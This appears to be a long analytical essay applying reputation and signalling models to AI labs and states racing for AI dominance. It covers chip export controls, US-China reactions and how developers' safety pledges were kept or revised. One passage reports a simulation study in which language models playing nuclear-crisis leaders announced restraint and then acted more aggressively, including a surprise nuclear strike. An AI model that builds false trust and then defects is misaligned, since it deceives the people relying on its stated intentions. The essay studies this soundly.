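Let G be what an opportunist gains in one round by betraying the people who trust it, and v the extra amount it earns in each later round if they still trust it. Suppose that one betrayal ends the trust for good. The opportunist then loses v in the next round, which is worth v·d today, and v in the round after that, which is worth v·d², and so on. These losses add up to v·d/(1 − d), so the opportunist keeps its good name only if

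G ≤ v·d/(1 − d)

If d is 0.8 and v is 1, future trust is worth 4, so the opportunist resists a gain of 3 but takes a gain of 10. It would need a d of about 0.91 to resist the larger gain. Mailath and Samuelson's firm, which kept up high effort whenever d was at least one half, is the case where G and v are both 1.

Hua and Watson (2022), in *Starting small in project choice*, use an equivalent condition to sort people into types. A good type gains little enough from betrayal that it can cooperate forever, while a bad type will eventually betray.

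The condition depends on the ratio of G, the gain from betraying trust, to v, what trust earns each round, so large stakes alone do not harm a reputation. A lab that resists a gain of $3 million when trust earns it $1 million a round will also resist $3 billion when trust earns it $1 billion. For a given G, a higher v makes an opportunist behave better. Salonen and Wiberg's *Reputation Pays* (1987) applies Kreps and Wilson's reasoning to political appointments and suggests that an attractive post can keep a revolutionary quiet for a very long time without changing his beliefs.

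### Steady growth and a sudden jump

If G and v both grow by the same percentage every round, future trust is worth more than it would be at constant stakes, as if d were multiplied by the growth factor. The illustrative figures below start from d = 0.8 and v = 1.

| Change in the stakes each round | Effective d | Largest gain the opportunist resists |
|---|---|---|
| 10% fall | 0.72 | 2.6 |
| None | 0.80 | 4 |
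| 10% growth | 0.88 | 7.3 |
| 15% growth | 0.92 | 11.5 |
| 20% growth | 0.96 | 24 |

An opportunist that would take a gain of 10 at constant stakes turns it down if the stakes grow by at least about 14% a round. Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* includes the same effect. When its two AI firms advance side by side, both firms' profits grow, and this growth partly offsets their discount rate.

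Reputation can fail to prevent betrayal when the prize for it jumps but the value of trust stays the same. If G rises to 30 in one round and v stays at 1, the opportunist betrays, because future trust is still worth only 4. If v also rose to 10 from then on, future trust would be worth 40 and the opportunist would resist. Similarly, a lab has a stronger reason to behave well if its new model brings in far more money from trusting customers. The danger is a model that would let the lab win the whole race by breaking one promise.

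An expected jump in stakes also changes behavior before it happens. With the same d and v, an opportunist that would normally take a gain of 10 passes it up if it expects a chance to gain 30 within the next six rounds, because it needs a good reputation to get that chance.

### The disguised enemy

*A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) studies someone who must decide whether to trust a person whose motives are uncertain and who can show reliability only through actions. In one of its models, as Hua and Watson describe it, an informed adviser who may be a friend or an enemy advises a decision maker, and chance determines how important each round's decision is. An enemy has a reason to act like a friend at first and to exploit the decision maker's trust once a decision is important enough.

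In an invented example, the decision maker thinks there is a 90% chance that the adviser is a friend, and follows the advice as long as that chance is at least 80%. Nine in ten decisions are minor, and the rest are important. An enemy gains 1 by giving bad advice on a minor decision, 20 by giving it on an important one, and nothing by giving good advice. One piece of bad advice ends the trust. If d is 0.8, waiting for an important decision is worth about 5.7 to an enemy, so it never gives bad advice on a minor one.

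Friends and enemies behave identically on minor decisions, so a hundred pieces of good advice on such decisions leave the decision maker's estimated probability that the adviser is a friend at 90%. Good advice on one important decision raises it to 100%.

An AI lab that publishes its safety reports on time and delays a chatbot by a few weeks has shown how it behaves when restraint requires little sacrifice. Such records are still useful because they help outsiders identify early the labs that break small promises. But a good record is weak evidence of what a lab would do with a model that could put it permanently ahead.

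Other models describe similar patience. Bils, Judd and Smith (2024) model a spy who avoids using secret information so that the target, believing the spy knows nothing, acts more openly. In *Dynamic Persuasion* (2026), one possible policy for a sender is to report honestly until trust reaches an upper threshold and then deceive until it falls below a lower one. Between the thresholds, the sender may be honest or deceptive at the same level of trust, so an observer who knows only that level cannot tell which to expect.

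*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) gives an example from 21 simulated crises in which language models played the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each turn, a model announced an intention and then chose an action that could differ from it. Claude Sonnet 4 did what it had announced 84% of the time at low stakes. Once a crisis reached the nuclear level, 70% of its middle-level actions and 60% of its high-level ones were more aggressive than announced. Its opponents still rated its signals highly credible about half the time.

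Payne interprets this as a deliberate strategy of building trust. The pattern could also arise if the model announced its intentions sincerely and then escalated whenever it was losing. Either way, its opponents could not safely predict its conduct in a serious crisis from its conduct in a mild one. In one game with a deadline, GPT-5.2 showed restraint for 18 turns and then chose a large nuclear attack on the nineteenth. Its opponent, Gemini 3 Flash, had predicted a conventional attack, citing GPT-5.2's habit of doing less than it threatened.

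### Starting small

If bad types wait for high stakes, partners can try raising the stakes slowly. In Sobel's other model, a lender who doesn't know whether a borrower is a friend or an enemy makes small loans at first and gradually larger ones. Watson (1999), in *Starting small and renegotiation*, studied two partners who doubt each other and set the stakes together, starting low. Good types can then cooperate however pessimistic they are at the start.

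The stakes have to rise slowly enough for a bad type to prefer betraying early. Suppose an opportunist with a d of 0.8 gains ten times as much from betrayal as it earns from a round of trust. If it expects the stakes to grow by less than about 14% a round, it betrays at once, when the damage is small. If it expects faster growth, it waits. In the earlier illustration, the opportunist began to resist a gain of 10 at this same rate, so growth fast enough to deter betrayal also keeps others from identifying the opportunist. It betrays once the growth stops, when the stakes are at their highest.

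Partners who start at 1% of the full stakes and raise them by 13% a round need 38 rounds to reach the full amount. If each round is a six-month training generation, that takes 19 years.

Partners will also want to raise the stakes quickly. After the bad types have betrayed, anyone left looks trustworthy, and there seems to be no reason to keep the stakes low. But a bad type that expects a jump to full stakes will wait for it before betraying. Watson therefore looked for a schedule that partners would not want to renegotiate. Hua and Watson did the same for a manager who sets the stakes and a worker who may be any of many bad types. In their solution, the stakes start low and rise gradually to the maximum. Workers who gain more from betrayal are in effect less patient, so different types may betray at different points. Watson's *Starting Small and Commitment* covers the equilibria that are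 best for the partners, in which the types separate quickly.

In *Building Rational Cooperation On Their Own* (Andreoni, Kuhn and Samuelson, 2018), pairs of strangers played a prisoner's dilemma twice and divided a fixed total stake between the two games. Pairs earned most when they kept about 60% of the stake for the second game, and they earned more when they chose the division themselves than when a computer imposed the same one. Participants moved towards the 60% division with practice, so people seem to partly understand how stakes affect cooperation. Andreoni and colleagues explain that a larger second game would not help because more people who intend to defect later would cooperate in the first game, so cooperation there would predict less. Defecting in the second game would also be more tempting. The best second game was therefore only one and a half times the size of the first,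 whereas the largest prize in AI could be many times larger than anything that has tested a lab before.

Businesses also start small to test a partner's ability. Rauch and Watson (1999), in *Starting Small in an Unfamiliar Environment*, model buyers who place trial orders with firms in developing countries to find out whether the firms can handle a large project. A company's pilot project with an AI model similarly helps it judge the model's abilities, but gives it much less information about whether the developer would break its word for a larger prize.

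Watson's approach also assumes that the gain from betrayal rises in proportion to the stakes, so a partner who is good at low stakes is also good at high ones. In a race for a dominant position, the last step may be worth far more than the earlier ones. A lab could then be a good type at every stage except the last, and no schedule of small steps would reveal this in time.

### A winner that needs nobody's trust

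High stakes can also lower v. A lab needs people's trust to get customers, staff, investors and permission to operate. If its AI could do its research, the lab would lose little when researchers refused to join. If it had no serious competitor, dissatisfied customers would have nowhere else to go. In the illustration, cutting v from 1 to 0.1 cuts the largest gain that the opportunist resists from 4 to 0.4.

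Patell and Guest argue that a country that gained a decisive advantage from AI might care much less about how others treated it, so the damage to its reputation from breaking a promise could become negligible. They do not expect reputation to stop mattering entirely, because a country might prefer being prosperous and admired to ruling as a tyrant. They also stress that such an advantage may never be technically possible. But a rival that thinks it is possible has a reason to discount promises made before the race is won, however well the other side has kept its word so far.

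### Does restraint at high stakes prove sincerity?

One reply is that high stakes are what make restraint informative. In the adviser example, a single important decision answered a question that a hundred minor ones had not.

But the decision maker could learn this only by trusting the adviser with an important decision, which carried a one-in-ten risk of betrayal. If the betrayal would be irreversible, as a rival's victory in an AI race might be, the evidence would come too late to help. Refusing a prize also shows restraint only for prizes up to that size. The opportunist that passed up a gain of 10 while waiting for 30 looked the same as a committed type.

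Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms is strong evidence of how the company handles temptations of similar size, but much weaker evidence of what it would do if restraint meant losing the race. Patell and Guest report that the department's AI awards to Anthropic and three other developers had a ceiling of $200 million, though the supply chain label raised the cost of refusing.

### Would fear of a shared disaster be enough?

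A developer that expects to suffer in a disaster has a reason to be careful even if no one is watching. In the illustration, trust is worth 4 and betrayal gains 10, so the developer's own expected loss from a disaster must be at least 6 to offset the difference. If betrayal carried a 15% chance of disaster, the developer's loss in that disaster would have to be at least 40, four times the gain from betrayal. An owner who expects to die in the disaster might well put the loss that high, but a company that counts only its profits may not.

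Fudenberg and Koh study firms of the second kind, which lose only their future profits. Of the two patterns in their model, only racing can be an equilibrium when the risk of disaster is low, and only pacing can when it is high. Suppose racing raises both firms' profits by 20% a year and pacing raises them by 10%. In the simplest version of the model, where the risk is constant once capabilities get ahead of safety, the firms prefer pacing together only if racing brings a risk of disaster above about 10% a year. Many people would consider a much smaller risk unacceptable, but these firms would keep racing at that level. Pacing is also harder to sustain if a firm can build up capabilities internally before its rival sees them.

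*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* reaches a similar result for two countries choosing whether to pause work on superintelligence, with a 15% risk of catastrophe if a country races. Pausing serves a country's own interests only if it thinks losing control would be bad enough compared with the advantage of winning. The countries are most tempted to race when they are nearly level. When one is ahead, it may pause out of fear while the other races to overtake it. A leader that expects this gains less safety from pausing, because its rival may cause the disaster anyway.

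Fear of disaster can therefore restrain a developer when reputation does not, but only if the developer thinks the risk is high. Outsiders cannot observe what its leaders believe about the risk, so they must again infer a private characteristic from conduct.

### Can boards, laws and employees hold a lab to its word?

Institutions can add a penalty where the loss of trust is too small to deter a breach. In the illustration the missing amount is again 6, so a fine of 12 would be enough if regulators caught half of all breaches. But a company cannot pay more than it owns, so fines are a weaker deterrent when the prize is very large. The state laws passed so far mainly require reports and audits, which make a breach easier to detect but do not necessarily stop a release.

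A company's own rules are easier to change. Anthropic, for example, revised its safety policy in 2026. A board can enforce such rules only if it can survive a dispute with the people who run the company. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 and reinstated him within days, after most of the staff had threatened to leave.

Employees can punish a broken promise when they have somewhere else to go. *A Reputation for Honesty* (Fudenberg, Gao and Pei, 2020) cites the investment bank First Boston, which defaulted on promised bonuses in the early 1990s and lost many key staff to its rival Merrill Lynch as a result. The bank had broken its promise to those employees and could not easily replace them. AI researchers are in a weaker position when the promise was made to the public. Google's staff objected to its classified Pentagon deal but did not stop it. If AI systems take over much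 of the research, a threat to resign will lose force at about the time the stakes are highest.

Fudenberg and colleagues also find that a player with a reputation for honesty may have to choose between promises that others readily believe and promises that would be most valuable if believed. A lab's promise to stop just short of a decisive lead would probably be very valuable if believed, but hard for others to believe.

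Patell and Guest suggest that a state could put assets in escrow with a third party that would return them only if the state kept its commitment. A lab could do the same, and it would then risk losing the deposit even if customers and employees did not want to punish it. In the illustration, the deposit would have to be worth at least 6 to the lab when it is tempted to break its commitment. However, money may matter much less to a lab that is about to win, and the third party must still be able to refuse to return the deposit.

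## Do governments earn reputations for resolve or restraint in AI?

No court can force a powerful state to keep a promise or carry out a threat, so other governments have to judge whether it will. Political scientists disagree about how much those governments rely on the state's past conduct.

### Does backing down once invite the next challenge?

In *Arms and Influence* (1966), Thomas Schelling argued that a state's commitments depend on one another. A government that gives up a place of little value teaches its rivals to expect the same elsewhere, so it may be right to fight for that place anyway. He thought the United States had fought in Korea to save face rather than to save South Korea, and that saving face was worth thirty thousand American lives. His reasoning is similar to that of a chain store that fights in one town to protect its position in others.

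In *Reputation and International Politics* (1996), Jonathan Mercer doubted that governments earn reputations for resolve. He drew on a finding from psychology that people tend to blame conduct they dislike on the other side's character and attribute conduct they welcome to circumstances. Observers of the same action may therefore draw opposite conclusions.

| Observer | If the state stands firm | If the state backs down |
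|---|---|---|
| Its adversary | Dislikes this, and concludes that the state is resolute | Welcomes this, and credits the circumstances |
| Its ally | Welcomes this, and credits the circumstances | Dislikes this, and concludes that the state is unreliable |

Mercer examined three crises before the First World War, two over Morocco and one over Bosnia, and concluded that a reputation for resolve is rarely worth a war. He argues that a state seldom looks weak to its enemies, and that fighting does little to convince its allies of its resolve.

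Daryl Press, in *Calculating Credibility* (2005), compared two explanations of how leaders judge a threat. They might look at whether the state carried out earlier threats, or at whether it has the power and motive to carry out this one. He studied German judgements of Britain and France before the Second World War, and Western judgements of the Soviet Union in the crises over Berlin and Cuba. From 1958, Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev repeatedly set deadlines over Berlin and let them pass. American and British officials still took his threats increasingly seriously because Soviet nuclear forces were growing.

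Mercer and Press each studied a few crises that had already begun. Alex Weisiger and Keren Yarhi-Milo argued in *Revisiting Reputation* (2015) that such studies miss much of the effect of reputation, because a good reputation should stop many crises from starting. In the chain-store example, most challengers never enter, so a historian who read only the records of actual entries would miss nearly all of that effect. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo analyzed a large number of military disputes statistically and found that states that had backed down in the past were more likely to face new challenges.

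This is better evidence for Schelling's claim than a handful of crises, but it shows only a correlation, and a state may back down because of a weakness that also attracts the next challenger. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo also point out that leaders learn what a state cares about partly from its past actions, so judging a state by its interests is not fully separate from judging it by its record. Reputation models treat the two together, since a player's type includes what it values.

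### Chip controls and minerals

Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of the advanced chips used to train AI models. In April 2025 the Trump administration began requiring a licence for the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier limits. In July it agreed to grant licences, and in August it arranged to take 15% of the revenue. In December Trump said that Nvidia could sell China a more powerful chip, the H200, if the government received 25%.

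A government committed to denying China advanced chips would not have allowed these sales, so Beijing could conclude that at least some American limits are negotiable. But the concessions don't show that Washington lacks resolve in general, since Nvidia lobbied for the sales and some officials argued that they would keep China dependent on American technology.

China also had export controls to bargain with. In December 2024 it responded to wider US chip controls by banning exports to the United States of minerals including gallium, germanium and antimony. It added controls on certain rare earths in April 2025 and greatly widened them that October, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026) reports that these controls helped push Washington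 to back down in the 2025 trade war. The two governments then agreed a truce, and China suspended the mineral ban until 27 November 2026.

Schelling and Press would both have expected China's threats to work by then. China had retaliated before, and it could do so again because it produces 99% of the world's primary low-purity gallium. The case can't show whether China's past retaliation or its power to retaliate again mattered to Washington.

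The truce came under strain on 16 November 2026, when the US Commerce Department issued a rule aimed at Chinese companies that use American chips in other countries' data centres. CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) describes new licence requirements for Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, and says companies with pending sales have 90 days to obtain licences. The rule could matter a great deal, because the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that rented overseas data centres would supply nearly a third of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027.

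China's record of retaliation did not prevent this rule, though it may have prevented harsher ones that nobody outside the US government knows about. In June, China's Commerce Ministry responded to an earlier US move against chip "loopholes" by urging Washington to correct its practices (Global Times, *China urges US to correct erroneous practices*, 2026). This time it threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026), but a week later it extended the suspension of the mineral ban.

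The ministry had set no deadline, so the extension was not quite a retreat. It also lasts only about six weeks, until 10 January, so China will soon have another chance to retaliate without announcing a new restriction. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University told The Straits Times that Beijing keeps a "re-escalation switch" in case the next American move goes further.

The table lists what a rival might infer from each move, along with other explanations for the move. The inferences are illustrative, and the explanations come mostly from the news reports.

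| Conduct | Possible inference | Other explanations |
|---|---|---|
| The US allows H20 and H200 sales | American limits have a price | Lobbying; a wish to keep China dependent; China's hold over minerals |
| China restricts minerals and rare earths | China answers every new curb | Some controls answered tariffs, not chip rules; a near-monopoly makes retaliation cheaper |
| The US tightens chip rules during the truce | Washington will keep tightening whatever China does | A scandal at Nvidia; Republican losses in the midterm elections; a loophole in existing rules |
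| China extends the suspension | China will tolerate more curbs | A leadership congress in 2027; uncertainty over enforcement; hopes of dealing directly with Trump |

The timing of the chip rule supports the explanations in the last column. CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access* reports that the rule came after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned amid concern about his links to a suspected Chinese spy. Trump then pressed Nvidia to bring Huang back. Dennis Wilder, a former CIA official, called Huang's return a huge victory for China, saying it showed that Trump believes in technology exports regardless of what others in Washington want.

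It is also unclear whose reputation these events affect. Zhou Mi, a researcher at China's Commerce Ministry, explained Beijing's patience by saying that US agencies have "different practices". If Beijing treats Trump and the Commerce Department as separate actors, it can infer little about one's resolve from a tough rule issued by the other.

Governments might also threaten a rival's AI projects directly. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed that states deter one another from seeking dominance through AI by threatening sabotage. US agencies reported in 2024 that hackers backed by the Chinese state had gained lasting access to critical American infrastructure. On Press's view, a Chinese threat to cut the power to a data centre could be credible because China has that access and its survival might be at stake. On Schelling's view, the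 US government would also consider whether China had carried out smaller threats, such as those over chips.

### Why a leading state would want its rivals to trust it

Patell and Guest consider the opposite problem, in which a state needs others to believe that it will hold back. They imagine that the United States might use AI to gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning the lasting ability to get its way against any rival. A nuclear-armed rival might attack first if it believed that the United States was about to gain this advantage and would use it to "trample" the rival, meaning destroy its independence.

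Reassuring that rival would therefore protect the United States. Patell and Guest argue that the country would give up only the ability to trample others in return for a lower risk of a terrible war, though some American strategists might call this a concession. They cite periods of the Cold War when the United States built its nuclear forces for stability at the expense of its ability to win a nuclear war.

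Their appendix models the problem as a three-step game. State A sends a signal of restraint. State B then decides whether to start a preventive war. If B doesn't, A gains the advantage and decides whether to trample B. Trampling gains A nothing if it is restrained and V if it is aggressive. Each side loses c if there is a war.

Suppose V is 10, c is 1, and B is certain that A will gain the advantage. The results for the four kinds of costly signal are as follows.

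| Signal | When A pays | What would reassure B |
|---|---|---|
| Tied hands, such as a public promise | Only if it tramples B | A penalty of at least 10 |
| Sunk cost | At the start, whatever happens | No amount works |
| Instalment cost | Later, whatever A does | No amount works |
| Reducible cost, such as a deposit | At the start, but A recovers it by holding back | A deposit of at least 10 |

Sunk costs fail to signal restraint because the aggressive state has more to gain from avoiding war. A restrained A would give up at most 1 to avoid a war that would leave it 1 worse off. An aggressive A would give up as much as 11, since it would avoid the same war and gain 10 from trampling. An aggressive state will therefore make any sacrifice that a restrained state would. Instalment costs fail for the same reason. This result is worse for signalling than the usual one for costly signals, in which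 a sincere player will give up more than an impostor.

A promise or a deposit can work by changing what an aggressive state wants to do later. If state A would gain 10 by trampling state B but face a penalty of 12, A holds back even if it is aggressive. Aggressive and non-aggressive states send the same signal, so B doesn't learn which type A is, and doesn't need to. In this model, a state can make itself trustworthy without earning a reputation for restraint.

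Patell and Guest find one exception, in which a signal does reveal a state's type. An aggressive state may fear that if it leaves its advantage unused, the rival will catch up and threaten it later. If it fears this at least as much as an immediate war, and the penalty for breaking its promise is at least V + c, or 11 here, it will refuse to make the promise. Its refusal reveals its type, and the rival attacks. Sunk costs still do not reveal the type when this fear is added to the model.

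The main difficulty is that the penalty for breaking a promise may be too small to deter a government. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the country appeared to benefit, and a dominant country might no longer need other governments' trust. A record of keeping promises helps somewhat, because rivals find a new promise easier to believe and the state has more to lose by breaking it.

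### When power or leaders change

Patell and Guest call the first obstacle to reassurance the power-shift problem. Allies, trading partners and other nuclear powers constrain the United States today, so its present restraint is weak evidence of what it would do without those constraints. The adviser who behaves well on minor decisions poses the same difficulty. A shift in power also weakens penalties fixed in advance, because a deposit that looks enormous now could be trivial to a country made far richer by AI.

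The type-shift problem is that a government's aims can change, because new leaders take office or because current leaders become more aggressive as they get close to dominance. In the appendix, B attacks if the chance that a restrained A turns aggressive exceeds the threshold for preventive war, which was 10% in the earlier example.

Elections could use up that margin quickly. If each presidential election has a 5% chance of bringing in leaders who would trample B, the risk is just under 10% over two elections and about 14% over three. If B expected the advantage to arrive after the third election, it would attack even if it fully trusted the current president.

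The tied-hands solution still works if a restrained state later becomes aggressive, because it already requires a penalty big enough to restrain an aggressive state. The appendix therefore goes too far in presenting such shifts as a way for the solution to break down. They matter when the penalty is too small, or when new leaders value domination more, or care less about keeping their country's word, than was assumed when the penalty was set.

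Patell and Guest suggest several measures a government could take soon. Regular diplomacy gives rivals fresh evidence about the current leaders' aims, though leaders can easily misstate them. The government could appoint officials with a record of respecting other countries' sovereignty, write that principle into the documents specifying how its AI systems should behave, and let more members of Congress oversee secret weapons programmes. Congress could also demand a say before any first strike. Such laws would need careful wording, since one earlier bill covered only combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, and an attack by AI-designed weapons might meet neither condition.

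Some of these measures could backfire. A government that announces new limits on AI-derived weapons also suggests to its rivals that such weapons are close.

### Guarantees that remove the option

A state could instead make trampling impossible, which Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee. It might build AI systems that lack dangerous abilities, such as designing decisive weapons, or that refuse to use them whatever their operators ask. A rival that was sure of the guarantee would not need to guess at the motives of the state's leaders, now or after an election.

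No state can give such a guarantee today. Developers cannot yet make AI systems refuse reliably. A rival would have to verify the systems it knew about and be satisfied that there were no secret ones. An AI that did only peaceful research might still produce inventions with military uses. And each system would have to ensure that the systems it helped to build kept the same limits, which could make a mistake in those limits harder to correct.

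Weapons could have built-in limits on their use. An "active shield", an idea from the engineer Eric Drexler, would fire only in response to an attack. But its owner might fake an attack to unlock it, and an enemy might hide a real attack to keep it from firing. A simpler rule, such as disabling a missile that enters a certain country's airspace, would be harder to cheat because the weapon would only have to detect its own location.

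The deposit could be AI chips kept in another country. The United States would use them remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its commitment. This arrangement needs no date for returning the deposit, after which an aggressive state could attack freely. Another version would automatically lock or destroy some of a state's key assets if it struck first. Patell and Guest compare this automatic penalty with the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, under which UN sanctions would return after a complaint unless the Security Council voted to stop them. They think the United States is very unlikely to accept such limits on its sovereignty today.

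### A rival that isn't sure

All these results assume a rival that is certain the United States will gain a decisive advantage. Real governments would be much easier to reassure because they would be unsure whether such an advantage is possible, whether the United States would get it first, and whether it would use the advantage to dominate them.

Suppose a rival thinks there is a 50% chance that the advantage is possible and, if so, a 50% chance that the United States gets it first. The chance that the United States gets it first is then 25%. If the rival attacks only when the chance of an aggressive United States getting the advantage exceeds 10%, it can tolerate a 40% chance that the United States is aggressive. A rival certain that the United States would get the advantage could tolerate only 10%. Modest signals of restraint that would be too weak to prevent a war in the second case could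 therefore be enough in the first.

The rival may also expect to catch up within a few years, in which case American restraint has to last only that long. But its confidence could fall quickly if AI progress made an American advantage look more likely. If it saw an 80% chance of being at America's mercy, it could tolerate only a 12.5% chance that the United States is aggressive, even though American conduct had not changed.

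### How China read American calls to slow down

American calls for slower AI development partly test whether foreign observers believe in restraint. On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei published an essay arguing that leading labs must improve their models more slowly. The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026) reports that Sam Altman and Elon Musk later endorsed it.

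Chinese state media treated the essay as an attack. The Global Times called it a "Cold War playbook" for AI in an editorial. China Daily presented it as a response to Chinese competition, as Morales (2026) reports in *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*. Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun was less specific, warning that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global governance of AI, according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026).

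The essay gave them good grounds for this reading. Amodei said worldwide pacing would need China's cooperation, but he also called for continued limits on chip sales to China and said his measures could significantly widen America's lead over the next three to five years. In Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), the technology commentator Xiang Ligang called these positions contradictory. Outside state media, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute raised a similar concern, asking what cooperation on safety would look like if the United States restricts China's access to computing power.

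A later article, Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026), judged the labs by their spending. It noted that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares at a valuation of about $2 trillion and had agreed to buy computing power worth $35 billion from Lambda and $45 billion from Nscale, and had committed more than $100 billion to Amazon over ten years. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra earlier that month. The reporters argued that a company that believed in slowing down would behave differently. It is reasonable to ask for a costly signal, but a lab that wanted everyone to slow down together might still prepare to compete in case nobody did.

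Mercer's theory predicts much of this reaction. Chinese commentators explained the welcome part of the message, the offer to slow down, by circumstances such as the share sale and competition from cheap Chinese models. They explained the unwelcome part, the chip controls, by a lasting American desire for dominance. But the same articles quote American critics who also doubted the labs' motives, including former White House official David Sacks, so distrust of foreign rivals cannot fully explain the reaction.

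State media publish what the government wants readers to hear, which may differ from what officials believe. A blog post by Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, is better evidence of private opinion. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) quotes him as saying that he does not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to supply advanced AI openly and cheaply to everyone. He also wrote that he had to join the arms race because other companies would keep developing their models even if he held back. His colleagues may not share his views, but he reasons as if no one will show restraint.

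The essay was also a poor guide to American policy. The day after it appeared, Trump played down calls for his administration to slow AI development and said that "whoever wins AI, wins". The Pentagon had punished Anthropic that year for refusing to drop its limits on military use. Even a Chinese official who believed Amodei was sincere would have had little reason to expect restraint from the US government.

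Distrust did not prevent all cooperation. Two weeks after the essay, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and to hold talks on AI in November, as ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026) reports. Each government can want a warning when something goes wrong without believing that the other is restrained.

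## What have AI developers' safety pledges done to their reputations?

Since 2023 most leading AI developers have published policies on how they will handle dangerous models. Observers can use these policies to recognise a broken promise, so companies' record of keeping, changing and dropping them is the closest thing to a field test of the reputation models. Nobody has surveyed customers, rivals or officials before and after each event, so evidence of how their beliefs changed comes mostly from published reactions.

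### Anthropic's promise to pause

In September 2023, Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The company committed to adopting stricter safeguards whenever its models gained certain dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. It also committed to pausing development and deployment if the safeguards were not ready in time.

In CSET's terms this was a tied-hands signal, because Anthropic would suffer only if it broke the promise. The promise demanded almost nothing of the company in 2023, when, as Anthropic (2026) recalls, language models were essentially chat interfaces. An opportunist could have made the same promise, expecting to revise it before it became burdensome, so in theory it should not have changed anyone's estimate of the company's type. Eleven other companies later adopted similar frameworks, according to *Anthropic's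 RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's analysis for the research centre GovAI. Anthropic regards the spread of these policies as a success, though it is also what one would expect if they were easy to copy.

The promise also had an exception. A footnote in the first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, in October 2024, widened this to any case where a rival was about to reach one of the danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anyone who read the footnote knew that the promise to pause depended on what Anthropic's rivals did. Williams and Freund think that many people took the promise as binding anyway, and that Anthropic failed to correct them.

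The policy first became a noticeable burden in May 2025, when Anthropic activated its third level of safeguards, including filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons. The company says the burden was reasonable even if it acted alone, so an opportunist might have done the same.

Anthropic had committed small breaches before that. In October 2024 it disclosed that it had finished one set of evaluations three days late and had left some basic techniques out of others (Anthropic 2026). Observers who allow for accidents, like the lenders in Schmidt's example, would have lowered their estimate only slightly.

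### Exits and lapses at other developers

Before Anthropic rewrote its promises, several rivals had made theirs depend on what competitors did. Google warned in February 2025 that it might not adopt some protocols unless other developers adopted similar ones. In April 2025 OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Meta promised in February 2025 to stop developing any model that would uniquely enable a catastrophic attack if Meta could not reduce the danger. That promise would not cover a model that gave attackers no more help than a rival's.

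Companies also failed to keep simpler promises. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but did not publish its safety documentation until weeks later. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had pledged at a summit in Seoul in 2024 to publish a safety framework by February 2025. It produced a draft, gave itself three more months to finish it, missed that deadline too, and published the final version in August.

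*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the most systematic check of whether developers kept their pledges. It scored 16 companies on eight promises made to the US government in 2023. The average score was 53%. On protecting model weights from theft, the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero. OpenAI came first overall with 83%, although Anthropic has the stronger reputation for safety. The scores reflect only what companies had disclosed, so a careful but secretive company would have done badly. Even so, the results are hard to reconcile with most signatories being committed types, because publishing evidence of a kept promise usually takes little effort.

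### The rewrite of February 2026

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February and dropped the promise to pause. It separates what the company will do regardless of what its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic will keep its existing safeguards, publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and publicly grade itself against a list of nonbinding safety goals. Security strong enough to stop theft by a hostile state is now only a recommendation for the industry.

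Anthropic's main reason is that the danger to society depends on what every developer does. If one paused while the others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. The company added that this situation had not yet arisen.

Anthropic also gave practical reasons for changing its policy. The danger thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous, since its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge but even a long laboratory trial did not settle whether they were dangerous. Governments had acted more slowly than it had hoped. According to the research organisation RAND, the strictest security standard is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Williams and Freund also mention that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that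 a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could have forced a pause.

An appendix lists what Anthropic will do in response to competitors. The last column is an inference from the wording.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises | What could keep the promise from applying |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no rival will soon have one | To delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead | Rivals are usually close behind |
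| Strong evidence shows that every rival with such a model can make that argument | To match or exceed their safeguards, and to delay until it can | One rival that reveals too little |
| Strong evidence shows that a rival has a better safeguard, available at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily to delay | Disagreement about cost |

These promises resemble tit-for-tat, the matching strategy in the 1982 model of Kreps and colleagues, except that tit-for-tat begins with restraint. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic's old policy worked roughly that way, since it began with strict requirements that the company could relax if rivals did less. Under the new policy, Anthropic begins with weaker requirements and tightens them if rivals do more. If every lab adopted a policy like the new one, they could all be sincere and still wait for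 each other indefinitely.

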